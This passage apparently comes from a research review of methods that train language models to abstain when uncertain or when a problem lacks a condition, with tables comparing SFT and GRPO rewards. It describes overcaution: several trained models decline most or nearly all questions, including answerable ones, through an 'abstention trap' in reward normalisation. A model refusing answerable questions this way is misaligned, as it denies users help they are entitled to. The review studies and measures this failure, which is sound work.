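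The researchers also ran both tests with a prompt that required an answer. Accuracy barely changed with training, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The model's knowledge had changed little, but it had learned when to withhold an answer, even though the reward, taken literally, favours withholding nearly all of them.

A reply can contain many correct claims and still omit the ones the user needed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this with a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B with a stricter all-or-nothing reward. A reply lost the reward if any sentence was contradicted or merely unsupported. On questions about a supplied document, the share of replies without such a sentence rose from 44% to 81%. But the number of claims per reply halved, and the coverage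 score fell from 0.60 to 0.43. The model's win rate in creative writing also fell, from 21% to 11%.

Coverage barely changed on two of the other three tests. The paper's reported fall in average coverage, from 0.46 to 0.33, comes largely from the third, writing biographies without documents. Every trained version of Qwen had near-zero coverage on that test, even one rewarded only for coverage, so the untrained model's much higher score may reflect a difference in testing.

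Wang and colleagues got the best balance from a mixed reward, weighted 50% on the all-or-nothing check, 40% on coverage and 10% on beating the untrained model's reply. On the questions about a supplied document, this reward raised the share of fully supported replies to 58% and the coverage score to 0.75. An error no longer cancelled the credit for useful content, and leaving out a required point now lowered the reward.

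### Imitating answers with the doubtful claims removed

SFT can also teach a model to say less if the targets demonstrate it. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes its reasoning and an answer. An automatic check against web searches labels each step of the reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edits the answer to use only the reliable steps and add nothing new. The model is trained by SFT to produce both the labelled reasoning and the edited answer.

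Luo and colleagues compared this method with their own rerun of the binary reward on Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages over five sets of questions that call for long answers. Recall measures the number of supported claims in a reply relative to the number expected for that kind of question. The combined score balances precision and recall.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
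| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| SFT on edited answers | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |

SFT on edited answers raised precision by more than 10 points but lowered recall by 6. The binary reward changed little. On biographies its precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas SFT on edited answers reached 45.6%. The binary reward's result differs sharply from the large reduction that Chen, Asai and colleagues found on biographies. The rerun used different training prompts, taken from a Reddit forum, which may have suited the binary reward less well. Luo and colleagues also tuned the cut-off for a "reliable" step in their own method, and they report tests of different cut-offs on three of the five evaluation sets.

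Experiments on the larger Qwen3-14B separate the effects of the labels and the edits. The combined score was 67.5 before training, 68.0 after SFT with labelled reasoning but unedited answers, 69.7 with edited answers but no labels, and 73.1 with both. Imitating unedited answers again added very little, even with the labels. The 1.0-point gain from SFT in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* therefore seems to reflect the choice to imitate the best of eight whole replies rather than the limit of what SFT can do.

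## Search agents and the size of the reward for abstaining

A model with a search tool can look up facts it lacks, so it has to judge both what it already knows and whether another search would help. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for up to 20 turns, then either answer or reply "not enough information". One example question is how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle Emperor greeted a certain visitor. The model works out that the city is Nanjing, finds its highway density but not the total length, and abstains.

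The test has 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wei and colleagues also used the first two. Some runs began with a cold start, in which the model imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger open model, GPT-oss-120b. Others applied GRPO directly to the original model, in groups of 16 replies.

Zhang and colleagues rank the results by RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and precision (accuracy over the questions answered). If c, w and r are the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions, RA-F1 equals c/(c + w + r/2), so declining a question lowers the score less than answering it wrongly. AWA-RL, in the last two rows of the table, is their own method.

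| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no refusals (the cold start alone) | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| SFT, 10% refusals | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% | 0.555 |
| SFT, 30% refusals | 50.5% | 38.8% | 10.7% | 0.534 |
| GRPO, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 0.394 |
| Cold start, then the same | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 0.562 |
| GRPO, abstention reward 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
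| Cold start, abstention reward 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.556 |
| Cold start, abstention reward 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 0.561 |
| AWA-RL without a cold start | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 0.515 |
| Cold start, then AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.585 |

### Refusal examples, unanswerable questions and fixed rewards

After SFT on data that included refusals by the stronger model, the trained model declined 11 to 13% of questions, whether refusals made up 10, 20 or 30% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to teach a model when to abstain with SFT alone. But the refusals came from a different model, so they may not have matched the questions Qwen couldn't answer.

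SFT can also produce far higher refusal rates than those in the table. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on its own searches, using "I don't know" as the target when none of its attempts at a question had succeeded. The trained model declined 64 to 70% of questions on three test sets and 34% on a fourth. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.5%, compared with 51.5% for the untrained model.

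The effect of adding unanswerable questions to GRPO depended on whether the model had a cold start. Without one, the model declined 6% of test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and 52% when 30% were. After a cold start, it never declined more than 2%. A likely reason is that the cold-start data contained only successful searches, so the model rarely produced an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. But the test questions all have known answers, so the model may have learned to recognise the unanswerable training questions and been right not to decline the test questions.

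In one setup, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0 and no cold start, it answered 49.3% of questions correctly. With an abstention reward of 0.05, it declined to answer 99.9% of them. Under the answering threshold in the first section, a reward of 0.05 should favour abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 5%.

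### Why a tiny reward can stop a model answering

The explanation lies in how GRPO normalises rewards. Suppose a group of G replies contains k abstentions, each earning a, and G − k wrong answers, each earning a smaller amount w. The mean reward is w + (a − w)k/G, and the standard deviation is (a − w)√(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

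The difference a − w cancels, so in a group of 16 with one abstention and 15 wrong answers, the abstention has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer −0.26, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.8. If abstaining earns exactly the same as a wrong answer, every advantage is zero. In these groups, rewarding abstention even slightly more than a wrong answer therefore creates the full incentive to abstain.

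Groups that contain a correct answer do little to offset this. With one correct answer, 14 wrong answers and one abstention earning 0.05, the abstention's advantage is only −0.06. If the model gets a question right on 10% of attempts, a single abstention among 16 replies has an average advantage of about +0.6 across the possible groups, even though answering earns twice as much on average as abstaining. The average advantage becomes negative only when the model's success rate exceeds about 16%, roughly three times the intended threshold.

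As the model abstains more, fewer groups contain a correct answer, so more groups favour abstaining, and the model abstains even more often. Once every reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning.

*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and gives evidence that the groups responsible are common. The researchers sampled eight replies per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of factual questions, then excluded groups that could not affect abstention, such as those with only one kind of reply. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common among the rest. When the researchers trained the Llama model with TruthRL's ternary reward, its accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes tested. With the smallest batch size, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question.

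Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove the same cancellation in *EchoSpec* and test a direct remedy. They trained search agents with a reward of 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and −0.1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at about 9%. When they divided by the standard deviation as usual, the model was declining 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing prevented this.

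It also made the size of the penalty matter again. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.2, the abstention rate on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted from Wikipedia rose steadily from 31% to 45%, while accuracy on the intact corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### Delaying the reward

KARL keeps the usual normalisation but rewards abstention only in groups where none of the eight replies is correct. In those groups, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In all other groups, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earns −1. The rule for groups with no correct reply gives the same advantages as the ternary reward, as derived above, so it wouldn't prevent the trap on its own.

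The protection comes from training in two stages. In the first stage, which lasts for half of training, half of the questions use a binary reward, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

Both parts of the first-stage mixture matter. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the Llama model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer sampled any abstentions to reinforce. With no binary reward, it answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly and declined 50.0%. The half-and-half mixture gave 42.7% correct, 40.6% declined and 16.7% wrong. TruthRL's reward gave 34.9% correct, 53.6% declined and 11.5% wrong.

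Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On Llama, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong answers is 26.0 percentage points for KARL and 23.4 for TruthRL. On Qwen, KARL's share of correct answers is 26.3%, more than double TruthRL's, but its share of wrong answers is 24.2%, almost five times TruthRL's. The difference there is 2.1 points for KARL and 6.8 for TruthRL.

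Liu and colleagues also delay the reward. Abstaining earns 0.5 only in groups with no correct answer, and early in training only if fewer than 5% of replies are abstentions. Once the validation score stops improving, the reward applies more widely, except on questions where the model still gives many different answers. With a fixed reward of 0.5 in every group, Qwen2.5 3B declined 53.1% of questions and had an accuracy of 30.6%. Restricting the reward to groups with no correct answer lowered the abstention rate to 35.2% and raised accuracy to 37.8%. Adding the delay and the exception for varied answers lowered the abstention rate to 16.8% and raised accuracy to 44.8%. Restricting the reward to hard questions was not enough alone, because most questions are hard early in training.

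### AWA-RL's adjustable reward

AWA-RL gives each question its own abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues first run a version of the model trained without abstention on every training question and record its success rate p, with a minimum of 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is

$$R = 1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where γ is an exponent between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. A smaller γ gives a smaller reward for abstaining. For a question with a success rate of 10%, R is 0.90 if γ is 1 but only 0.37 if γ is 0.2. The model then needs a 37% chance of being right, rather than 90%, before answering pays. If its success rate has not changed since the first measurement, it does better to abstain on questions where that rate is below 50% with γ at 1, or below about 24% with γ at 0.2.

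A second adjustment depends on how often the model abstains across the whole batch. The expected refusal rate μ is the average of R over the batch. If the actual rate m is higher, the reward becomes

$$r = R - \frac{m-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R+1).$$

Suppose μ is 30% and the model declines 51% of questions. The excess is 21 points out of a possible 70, or 0.3. The reward for abstaining on the example question falls from 0.37 to 0.37 − 0.3 × 1.37, or about −0.04. If the model declines only 15%, half the expected rate, the reward instead rises halfway from 0.37 to 1, to about 0.68. Zhang and colleagues smooth and round the excess so that the reward doesn't change with every batch.

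In the first case, the reward for abstaining has fallen below 0, the reward for a wrong answer. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions now have a negative advantage, so training pushes the model back towards answering. Because normalisation removes the size of the gap, a penalty that lowered the reward to 0.01 would have left the advantages in these groups unchanged. The negative advantage probably explains why AWA-RL did not collapse even without a cold start, where the model declined 24.6% of questions with γ at 0.2.

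### How large the gain is

After a cold start, raising the abstention reward γ from 0 to 0.2 in AWA-RL increased precision from 0.559 to 0.662 but lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529. With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL had an RA-F1 of 0.585, which is 0.030 (about 5%) higher than that of the best SFT mixture. Per 100 questions, it gave almost the same number of correct answers as the SFT model (52.9 and 52.5) but about nine fewer wrong ones.

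That is a useful reduction in errors, but not all of it comes from the abstention reward. Unlike the SFT models, AWA-RL had a stage of reinforcement learning after its cold start, which included rewards for good citations. Among the other runs with both stages, the best RA-F1 was 0.562, from training with 30% unanswerable questions. AWA-RL scored 0.023 higher than that run.

The lead over SFT also varies by test set, at about 0.042 on MuSiQue, 0.035 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.013 on HotpotQA. The gain is smallest on HotpotQA, the only one of the three that supplied no questions for reinforcement learning. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.013 could easily be due to chance.

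The comparison also depends on the score used. Declining a question raises RA-F1 only if the model's chance of answering correctly is less than half the current score, or about 29% here. With γ = 0.2, the reward starts to favour answering at a similar chance, 24%, so it is not surprising that this setting did well. If the score is instead correct answers minus wrong ones, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 has a larger lead over the best SFT mixture, 25.0 to 15.9. But on that score a fixed reward of 0.6 reaches 29.7 and AWA-RL's best setting, γ = 1, reaches 29.9, so tailoring the reward to each question adds almost nothing for a user who wants that degree of caution.

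An outside test of the released AWA-RL model found no abstentions. Yang and colleagues gave it 507 questions after deleting the evidence for their answers. It guessed wrongly on 26.8%, ran out of space on 13.6% and tried to exceed the limit of four searches on the remaining 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues had allowed 20 turns, so most of these runs ended before the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. Some of the "wrong guesses" may also have been refusals, because AWA-RL's phrase, "not enough information", is not among the examples Yang and colleagues give of phrases that counted as abstentions. The result shows the risk of changing the search limit more than it shows that AWA-RL cannot abstain.

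### Two other settings, and what SFT beforehand adds

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they tried several fixed values for abstaining. The table shows the share of questions each model declined.

| Abstention reward | Threshold for answering | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
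|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A threshold of 50% is therefore above Granite's average chance of being right, and Granite went from rarely abstaining to mostly abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0. A reward that suits one model can thus make another abstain on most questions.

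TIAR, described in the section on TruthRL, avoids setting the reward for abstaining by hand. It applies its adjustment after the group's rewards are normalised. Pan and colleagues found that putting the same adjustment into the reward lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. Changing one reward shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, which weakens the signal from the rare correct answer on hard questions.

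When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, TIAR adds 1 to an abstention's advantage, whereas the binary reward in KARL's first stage removes the advantage altogether. TIAR did not collapse, but Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, so the test is weak evidence about longer runs. They describe no SFT stage before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

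Jha and colleagues tested SFT before reinforcement learning, and its benefits were doubtful. One version labelled a random 30% of questions "I don't know", and another used R-Tuning's labels. On MedMCQA with an abstention reward of −0.25, reinforcement learning alone gave Granite 46.4% correct and 46.4% wrong. Adding SFT on the random labels lowered these to 39% and 40%, so the model abstained more often but was no better at choosing when to abstain. SFT on the R-Tuning labels gave 47% and 45%, which is no real difference on a test of about 100 questions.

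On competition mathematics, Granite never abstained after reinforcement learning alone and solved 66% of problems. Adding SFT on random labels beforehand raised abstention to 39%, but the model then answered only 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly. Even among the problems it attempted, accuracy fell from 66% to about 57%. SFT got the model to try abstaining but made it much worse at solving problems. The runs also used different abstention rewards (−0.25 and −0.5), although the lower reward should have discouraged abstention.

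The cold start helped AWA-RL much more, raising RA-F1 from 0.515 to 0.585 at the same γ. It contained no refusals, but it taught the model to search well, which puts more correct answers into each group and so weakens the incentive to abstain. With the reward for abstaining fixed at 0.2, the model declined 92% of questions without a cold start and 24% with one.

Yang and colleagues also tested SFT alone, using data that demonstrated persistent searching and included a few hundred justified abstentions. On seven standard question sets, the Qwen2.5 7B model scored an RA-F1 of 41.5 out of 100 after SFT, 37.6 after reinforcement learning without SFT, and 40.1 after both. Adding reinforcement learning to SFT did not improve the balance between answering and abstaining, but it made the model harder to mislead. When the researchers planted eight copies of a false claim in the corpus, the model trained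 with SFT alone switched to it on 47% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 29% for the model trained with both.

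## Problems with a missing condition: Abstain-R1 and reasoning models

A search agent can look up a missing fact, but it can't look up a condition that the user left out of a problem. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find x² + y, given that x is positive and cos(arctan x) = x. The equation gives x² = (√5 − 1)/2, but nothing in the problem defines y. A model can invent a value for y, or decline and blame an irrelevant detail, but the user learns what to supply only if the model declines and points out that y is undefined.

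Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to do this. They first used SFT on about 4,600 examples from 12 of AbstentionBench's datasets, roughly half of them answerable. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, generated the reasoning and replies for these examples. They then used GRPO on mathematics problems from SUM, the dataset of altered competition problems described earlier. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable, and the model generated five replies to each problem.

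### The reward

| Problem | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" and a correct clarification | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" without a correct clarification | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

A reply in the required format earns one more point. Once all five replies follow the format, this point no longer affects the advantages. A clarification can be a question to the user or a statement of what is wrong with the problem. A small verifier model compares the clarification with a reference written in advance.

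On an answerable problem, this reward scores a wrong answer above an abstention, the reverse of TruthRL's ternary reward. It therefore trains the model to abstain when a problem is missing a condition, but to guess when a problem is merely too hard.

Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability q, would solve it with probability s if it were answerable, and would name the gap correctly with probability c if it were not. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when

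$$q\,(0.3 + 0.7c) - (1-q) > (1-q)\,s.$$

With s at 0.5, a model that can never identify the missing condition should abstain only when q is above 0.83. If it identifies the condition correctly 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.64. Also removing the −1 penalty would lower it to 0.37. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so these figures are only a guide to how the trained model behaves.

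### What each part of the training added

Liang and colleagues tested the model on Abstain-Test, which has about 2,900 questions from the same 12 datasets and SUM's test set. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the clarifications and agreed with human raters on 86 of 100. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are shares of answerable questions, and the last two are shares of unanswerable ones. All rows use the same 3-billion-parameter model.

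| Training | Correct | Wrongly declined | Declined | Declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| GRPO alone | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT alone | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the clarification reward | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
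| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| SFT on more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

After training with GRPO alone, the model declined to answer almost as often as it did after both SFT and GRPO, and it made fewer false refusals. But when it declined, it correctly identified the missing condition only 13% of the time, compared with 71% after SFT alone and 81% after both stages.

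The likely reason is that the untrained model almost never produced a correct clarification for GRPO to reinforce. It declined 6.4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, and on 0.8% it also identified what was missing. If these rates were the same for every problem, about 28% of groups of five responses would contain an abstention, but only about 4% would contain one with a correct clarification. The model therefore often received the 0.3 reward for abstaining but hardly ever the additional 0.7 for a correct clarification. SFT gives it examples of good clarifications to start from.

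The verifier made the 0.7 reward even rarer. In a sample of 174 clarifications on SUM problems, o4-mini accepted 153 and the verifier only 61. Liang and colleagues chose a strict verifier so that the model could not earn rewards with vague clarifications, and they give this strictness as one reason why GRPO needs SFT first.

After SFT, the clarification reward contributed little. GRPO raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined and said what was missing from 37.0% to 55.1%, a gain of 18 points. When the researchers removed that reward, 13 of those points remained. Most of the improvement came from declining more often, using a skill the model had already learned during SFT.

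Training on unanswerable questions also reduced accuracy on answerable ones. The model trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, 10 points more than Abstain-R1, but almost never declined to answer an unanswerable one. Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, but this is true only compared with the untrained model.

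### Prompting and a larger supervised dataset

Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's rates of abstention and clarification more than SFT on 4,600 examples did, but SFT gave more correct answers and fewer false refusals. Prompting worked even better on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which then answered 70.8% of answerable questions correctly, wrongly declined 15.0%, and declined 66.2% of unanswerable ones, identifying what was missing on 60.1%. It beat Abstain-R1 on three of these four measures, but it has ten times as many parameters.

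The last row of the table gives a stronger test of imitation. Liang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write replies to the problems used for GRPO, added them to the SFT data, and trained for as many steps as in the GRPO stage. The resulting model declined more unanswerable questions than Abstain-R1 (78.4% vs. 68.1%) and identified the missing information in more of them (63.6% vs. 55.1%). But it answered only 47.1% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1.

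Less than 4 points of that 10-point loss came from extra false refusals, and more than 6 came from extra wrong answers. Imitating another model's reasoning may have made the 3B model worse at solving problems, as it did in the TruthRL experiments. SFT on the model's own successful replies would test this explanation, but Liang and colleagues didn't try it.

Overall, the two methods perform about equally well. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, Abstain-R1 would succeed on 56% of questions and the larger SFT run on 55%, counting a reply as a success if it answers correctly or declines and names what is missing. Abstain-R1 is better for users whose questions are mostly complete, while the SFT model is better for those who often leave something out.

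Reinforcement learning offers more control over this balance, mainly through the penalty for declining answerable problems. Without the penalty, GRPO produced a model with similar accuracy and clarifications to the larger SFT run, but even more false refusals (36.2% against 24.1%). A penalty of 0.5 lowered false refusals to 22.8% and raised accuracy to 57.1%. Doubling it to 1 changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, possibly because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the penalty in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. SFT has no such penalty, but a developer could change the share of answerable examples, as Jain and colleagues did with their refusal data.

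A penalty for refusing solvable problems needs unsolvable problems in the training data to balance it. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise contradictory problems, such as a maze in which an obstacle blocks every route. They deducted 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. When the training data contained no unsolvable problems, this penalty made the models stop refusing altogether. When the data included them, the penalty slightly reduced detection of unsolvable problems and improved accuracy on solvable ones. With the full method, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, but only 40.4% of those in competition mathematics.

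Peng and colleagues also gave the model two ways to decline, one for an unsolvable problem and one for a problem beyond its ability. Abstain-R1 uses a single "I don't know" for both, and its reward penalises the model for giving that response when a solvable problem is too hard for it.

### Beyond the training problems

Abstain-R1's accuracy gain on Abstain-Test came largely from mathematics, the subject of the GRPO stage. On mathematics questions, correct answers rose from 46.6% to 71.2% and false refusals fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. But on world-knowledge questions, correct answers fell from 42.5% to 37.0% and false refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0%. The model also declined half of the fact-checking questions it should have answered.

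Liang and colleagues also tested the model on two benchmarks they had not used for training data. On SelfAware, where they again used only the unanswerable questions, training raised the share of questions the model declined from 82.3% to 91.4%. The high score before training shows that the model already abstained readily on questions such as those about the distant future, even though it answered mathematics problems that lacked a condition.

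Abstain-QA, introduced in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), is more informative because half of its multiple-choice questions are answerable. The original version includes an "I don't know" option, which Liang and colleagues removed so that abstaining would mean rejecting all the choices.

| Abstain-QA subset | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
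| Popular and obscure facts | 8.6% → 12.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% |
| School and university subjects | 4.6% → 2.6% | 15.0% → 14.6% |
| Carnatic music | 35.4% → 38.9% | 39.7% → 45.5% |
| All | 15.3% → 16.8% | 30.0% → 40.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the factual questions. On school and university subjects, the model declined no more unanswerable questions than before. On Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, it still declined answerable and unanswerable questions at similar rates. Overall accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (52.9% to 53.3%).

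Abstain-R1 did less well in an outside test, *DeclineCraft* (2026), which evaluates models on questions with retrieved documents and lets them answer from the documents or from their own knowledge. Abstain-R1, which had not been trained with retrieved documents, had an answer accuracy of 44.9%, against 49.1% for its baseline model. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention shifted the balance between answering and abstaining in the models it tested but did not improve the trade-off.

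### Answering with a formula

In the example with an undefined y, a model could also reply "0.618 + y". This solves as much of the problem as possible and lets the user fill in the value of y, but it would earn nothing under Abstain-R1's reward, which requires "I don't know".

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward such replies in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. On a problem with a missing condition, asking for it earns 1, giving a formula that contains the unknown earns 0.6, and abstaining earns 0.3. Answering from a stated assumption loses 0.3, and silently inventing a value loses 1. They compare this reward with a simpler one that favours "I don't know" on incomplete problems and a correct answer on complete ones.

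The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The behaviour score is an average over replies to 274 incomplete problems and uses the same five categories as the reward.

| Training | Behaviour score | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT cold start | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on complete problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Rewarding "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Rewarding five kinds of reply | 51.7 | 91.5% |

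Training with the graded reward scored only 3 points higher than rewarding "I don't know", even though the score uses the same categories as the graded reward. On Qwen3-14B, the difference was almost 8 points. The graded reward also reduced GSM8K accuracy less at both model sizes.

Early in training, the model learned to abstain, and later formulas and questions replaced some abstentions. Without the SFT cold start, it learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. This agrees with the Abstain-R1 ablations, where GRPO alone taught the model to decline but not to say what was missing. Tong and colleagues scored only one reply, so neither study shows whether the model could use the user's answer.

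### Noticing a gap without abstaining

These methods train a model to recognise that a problem is incomplete, but reasoning models often recognise this and answer anyway. s1.1 did so on the ladder problem described earlier. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same failure, and Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured it with three quantities:

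- The detection rate is the share of incomplete questions on which the model's reasoning mentions that something is missing.
- The overall abstention rate is the share on which its final answer is an abstention.
- Abstention at detection is the share of detected gaps that lead to an abstention.

A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels agreed with human ones about 96% of the time. Human annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that all of them mentioned the gap, so Gu and colleagues divide the overall abstention rate by the detection rate to calculate abstention at detection, the share of detected gaps on which a model abstains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap on 45.3% of questions but abstained on only 18.6%, so its abstention at detection was 41.1%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had a similar figure, 40.0%.

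Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model lists the given facts, notes that the total number of slices is missing, and writes the verdict "UNANSWERABLE". It must then stop reasoning and abstain. If the verdict is "ANSWERABLE", it goes on to solve the problem.

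A supervised warm-up on 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2 teaches this format. GRPO follows, with a reward made up of four parts:

1. The reply earns 1 for following the format.
2. It earns 1 if the final answer is consistent with the verdict.
3. If it meets both of these conditions, it earns 1 for abstaining on an incomplete question or correctly answering a complete one, and loses 1 for abstaining on a complete one.
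4. A failed reply gains or loses up to 0.1 depending on its length. When the model should have abstained, shorter replies score higher. When it answered a complete question wrongly or declined it, longer ones do.

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so when all eight replies fail in the same way and differ only in length, even this tenth of a point has as much effect as a larger difference would.

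Gu and colleagues tested both models on incomplete mathematics problems and on four AbstentionBench subsets, including medical cases. Each cell gives the 14B DeepSeek model's result first, then Qwen's.

| Training | Detected | Abstained | Abstention at detection | Complete questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3%, 52.9% | 18.6%, 21.1% | 41.1%, 40.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5%, 72.8% | 52.7%, 65.8% | 93.3%, 90.4% | 99.6%, 98.8% |
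| GRPO alone | 64.7%, 69.4% | 52.7%, 63.6% | 81.4%, 91.7% | 99.4%, 99.0% |
| SFT and GRPO with length term, no verdict | 67.9%, 78.0% | 61.1%, 69.2% | 90.0%, 88.7% | 97.7%, 98.4% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, SFT only | – | – | – | 88.9%, 76.8% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, SFT and GRPO | 80.5%, 70.3% | 79.7%, 67.7% | 99.1%, 96.4% | 94.1%, 95.9% |
| The same with the length term | 88.7%, 72.9% | 88.5%, 72.4% | 99.8%, 99.3% | 92.4%, 94.7% |

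GRPO alone abstained no more often than an untrained model prompted to check for missing information first. The supervised warm-up taught the verdict format but made the models too cautious, and Qwen declined almost a quarter of complete questions. GRPO then reduced this to about 4%. Gu and colleagues don't report how the models behaved on incomplete questions after the warm-up alone, so we don't know how much of the final abstention rate came from imitation.

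The length term raised the abstention rate by almost 9 points for the DeepSeek model and by 5 for Qwen. It also cut the average reply to an incomplete question from 522 tokens to 349 for DeepSeek and from 694 to 343 for Qwen.

The abstention rate after a missing condition is detected is near 100%, partly because the format forbids any attempt to solve the problem after an "UNANSWERABLE" verdict. Most of Qwen's remaining failures are gaps that it never detects. Its detection rate was 5 points higher when it was trained with SFT, GRPO and the length term but without the verdict, so the verdict format improved its overall abstention rate by only 3 points. The corresponding improvement for DeepSeek was 27 points. Each training configuration ran only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

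Training may also have reduced accuracy on complete questions by more than it first appears. Gu and colleagues report "correct rates" of 91.8% for the untrained DeepSeek model and 86.8% for the final one. These rates seem to cover only the questions that a model answered, because one of them is higher than the share of questions answered. If so, the final model answered about 80% of all complete questions correctly, and accuracy fell by almost 12 points rather than 5. For Qwen, the fall would be 9 points rather than 4.

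### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to make reasoning models stop once they have found that information is missing. The 83 people they studied took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, but the reasoning models usually wrote more on the unanswerable ones.

Their reward, called SURE, combines correctness with a penalty for continuing:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,A - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

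A is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. If there isn't one, the last term is zero.

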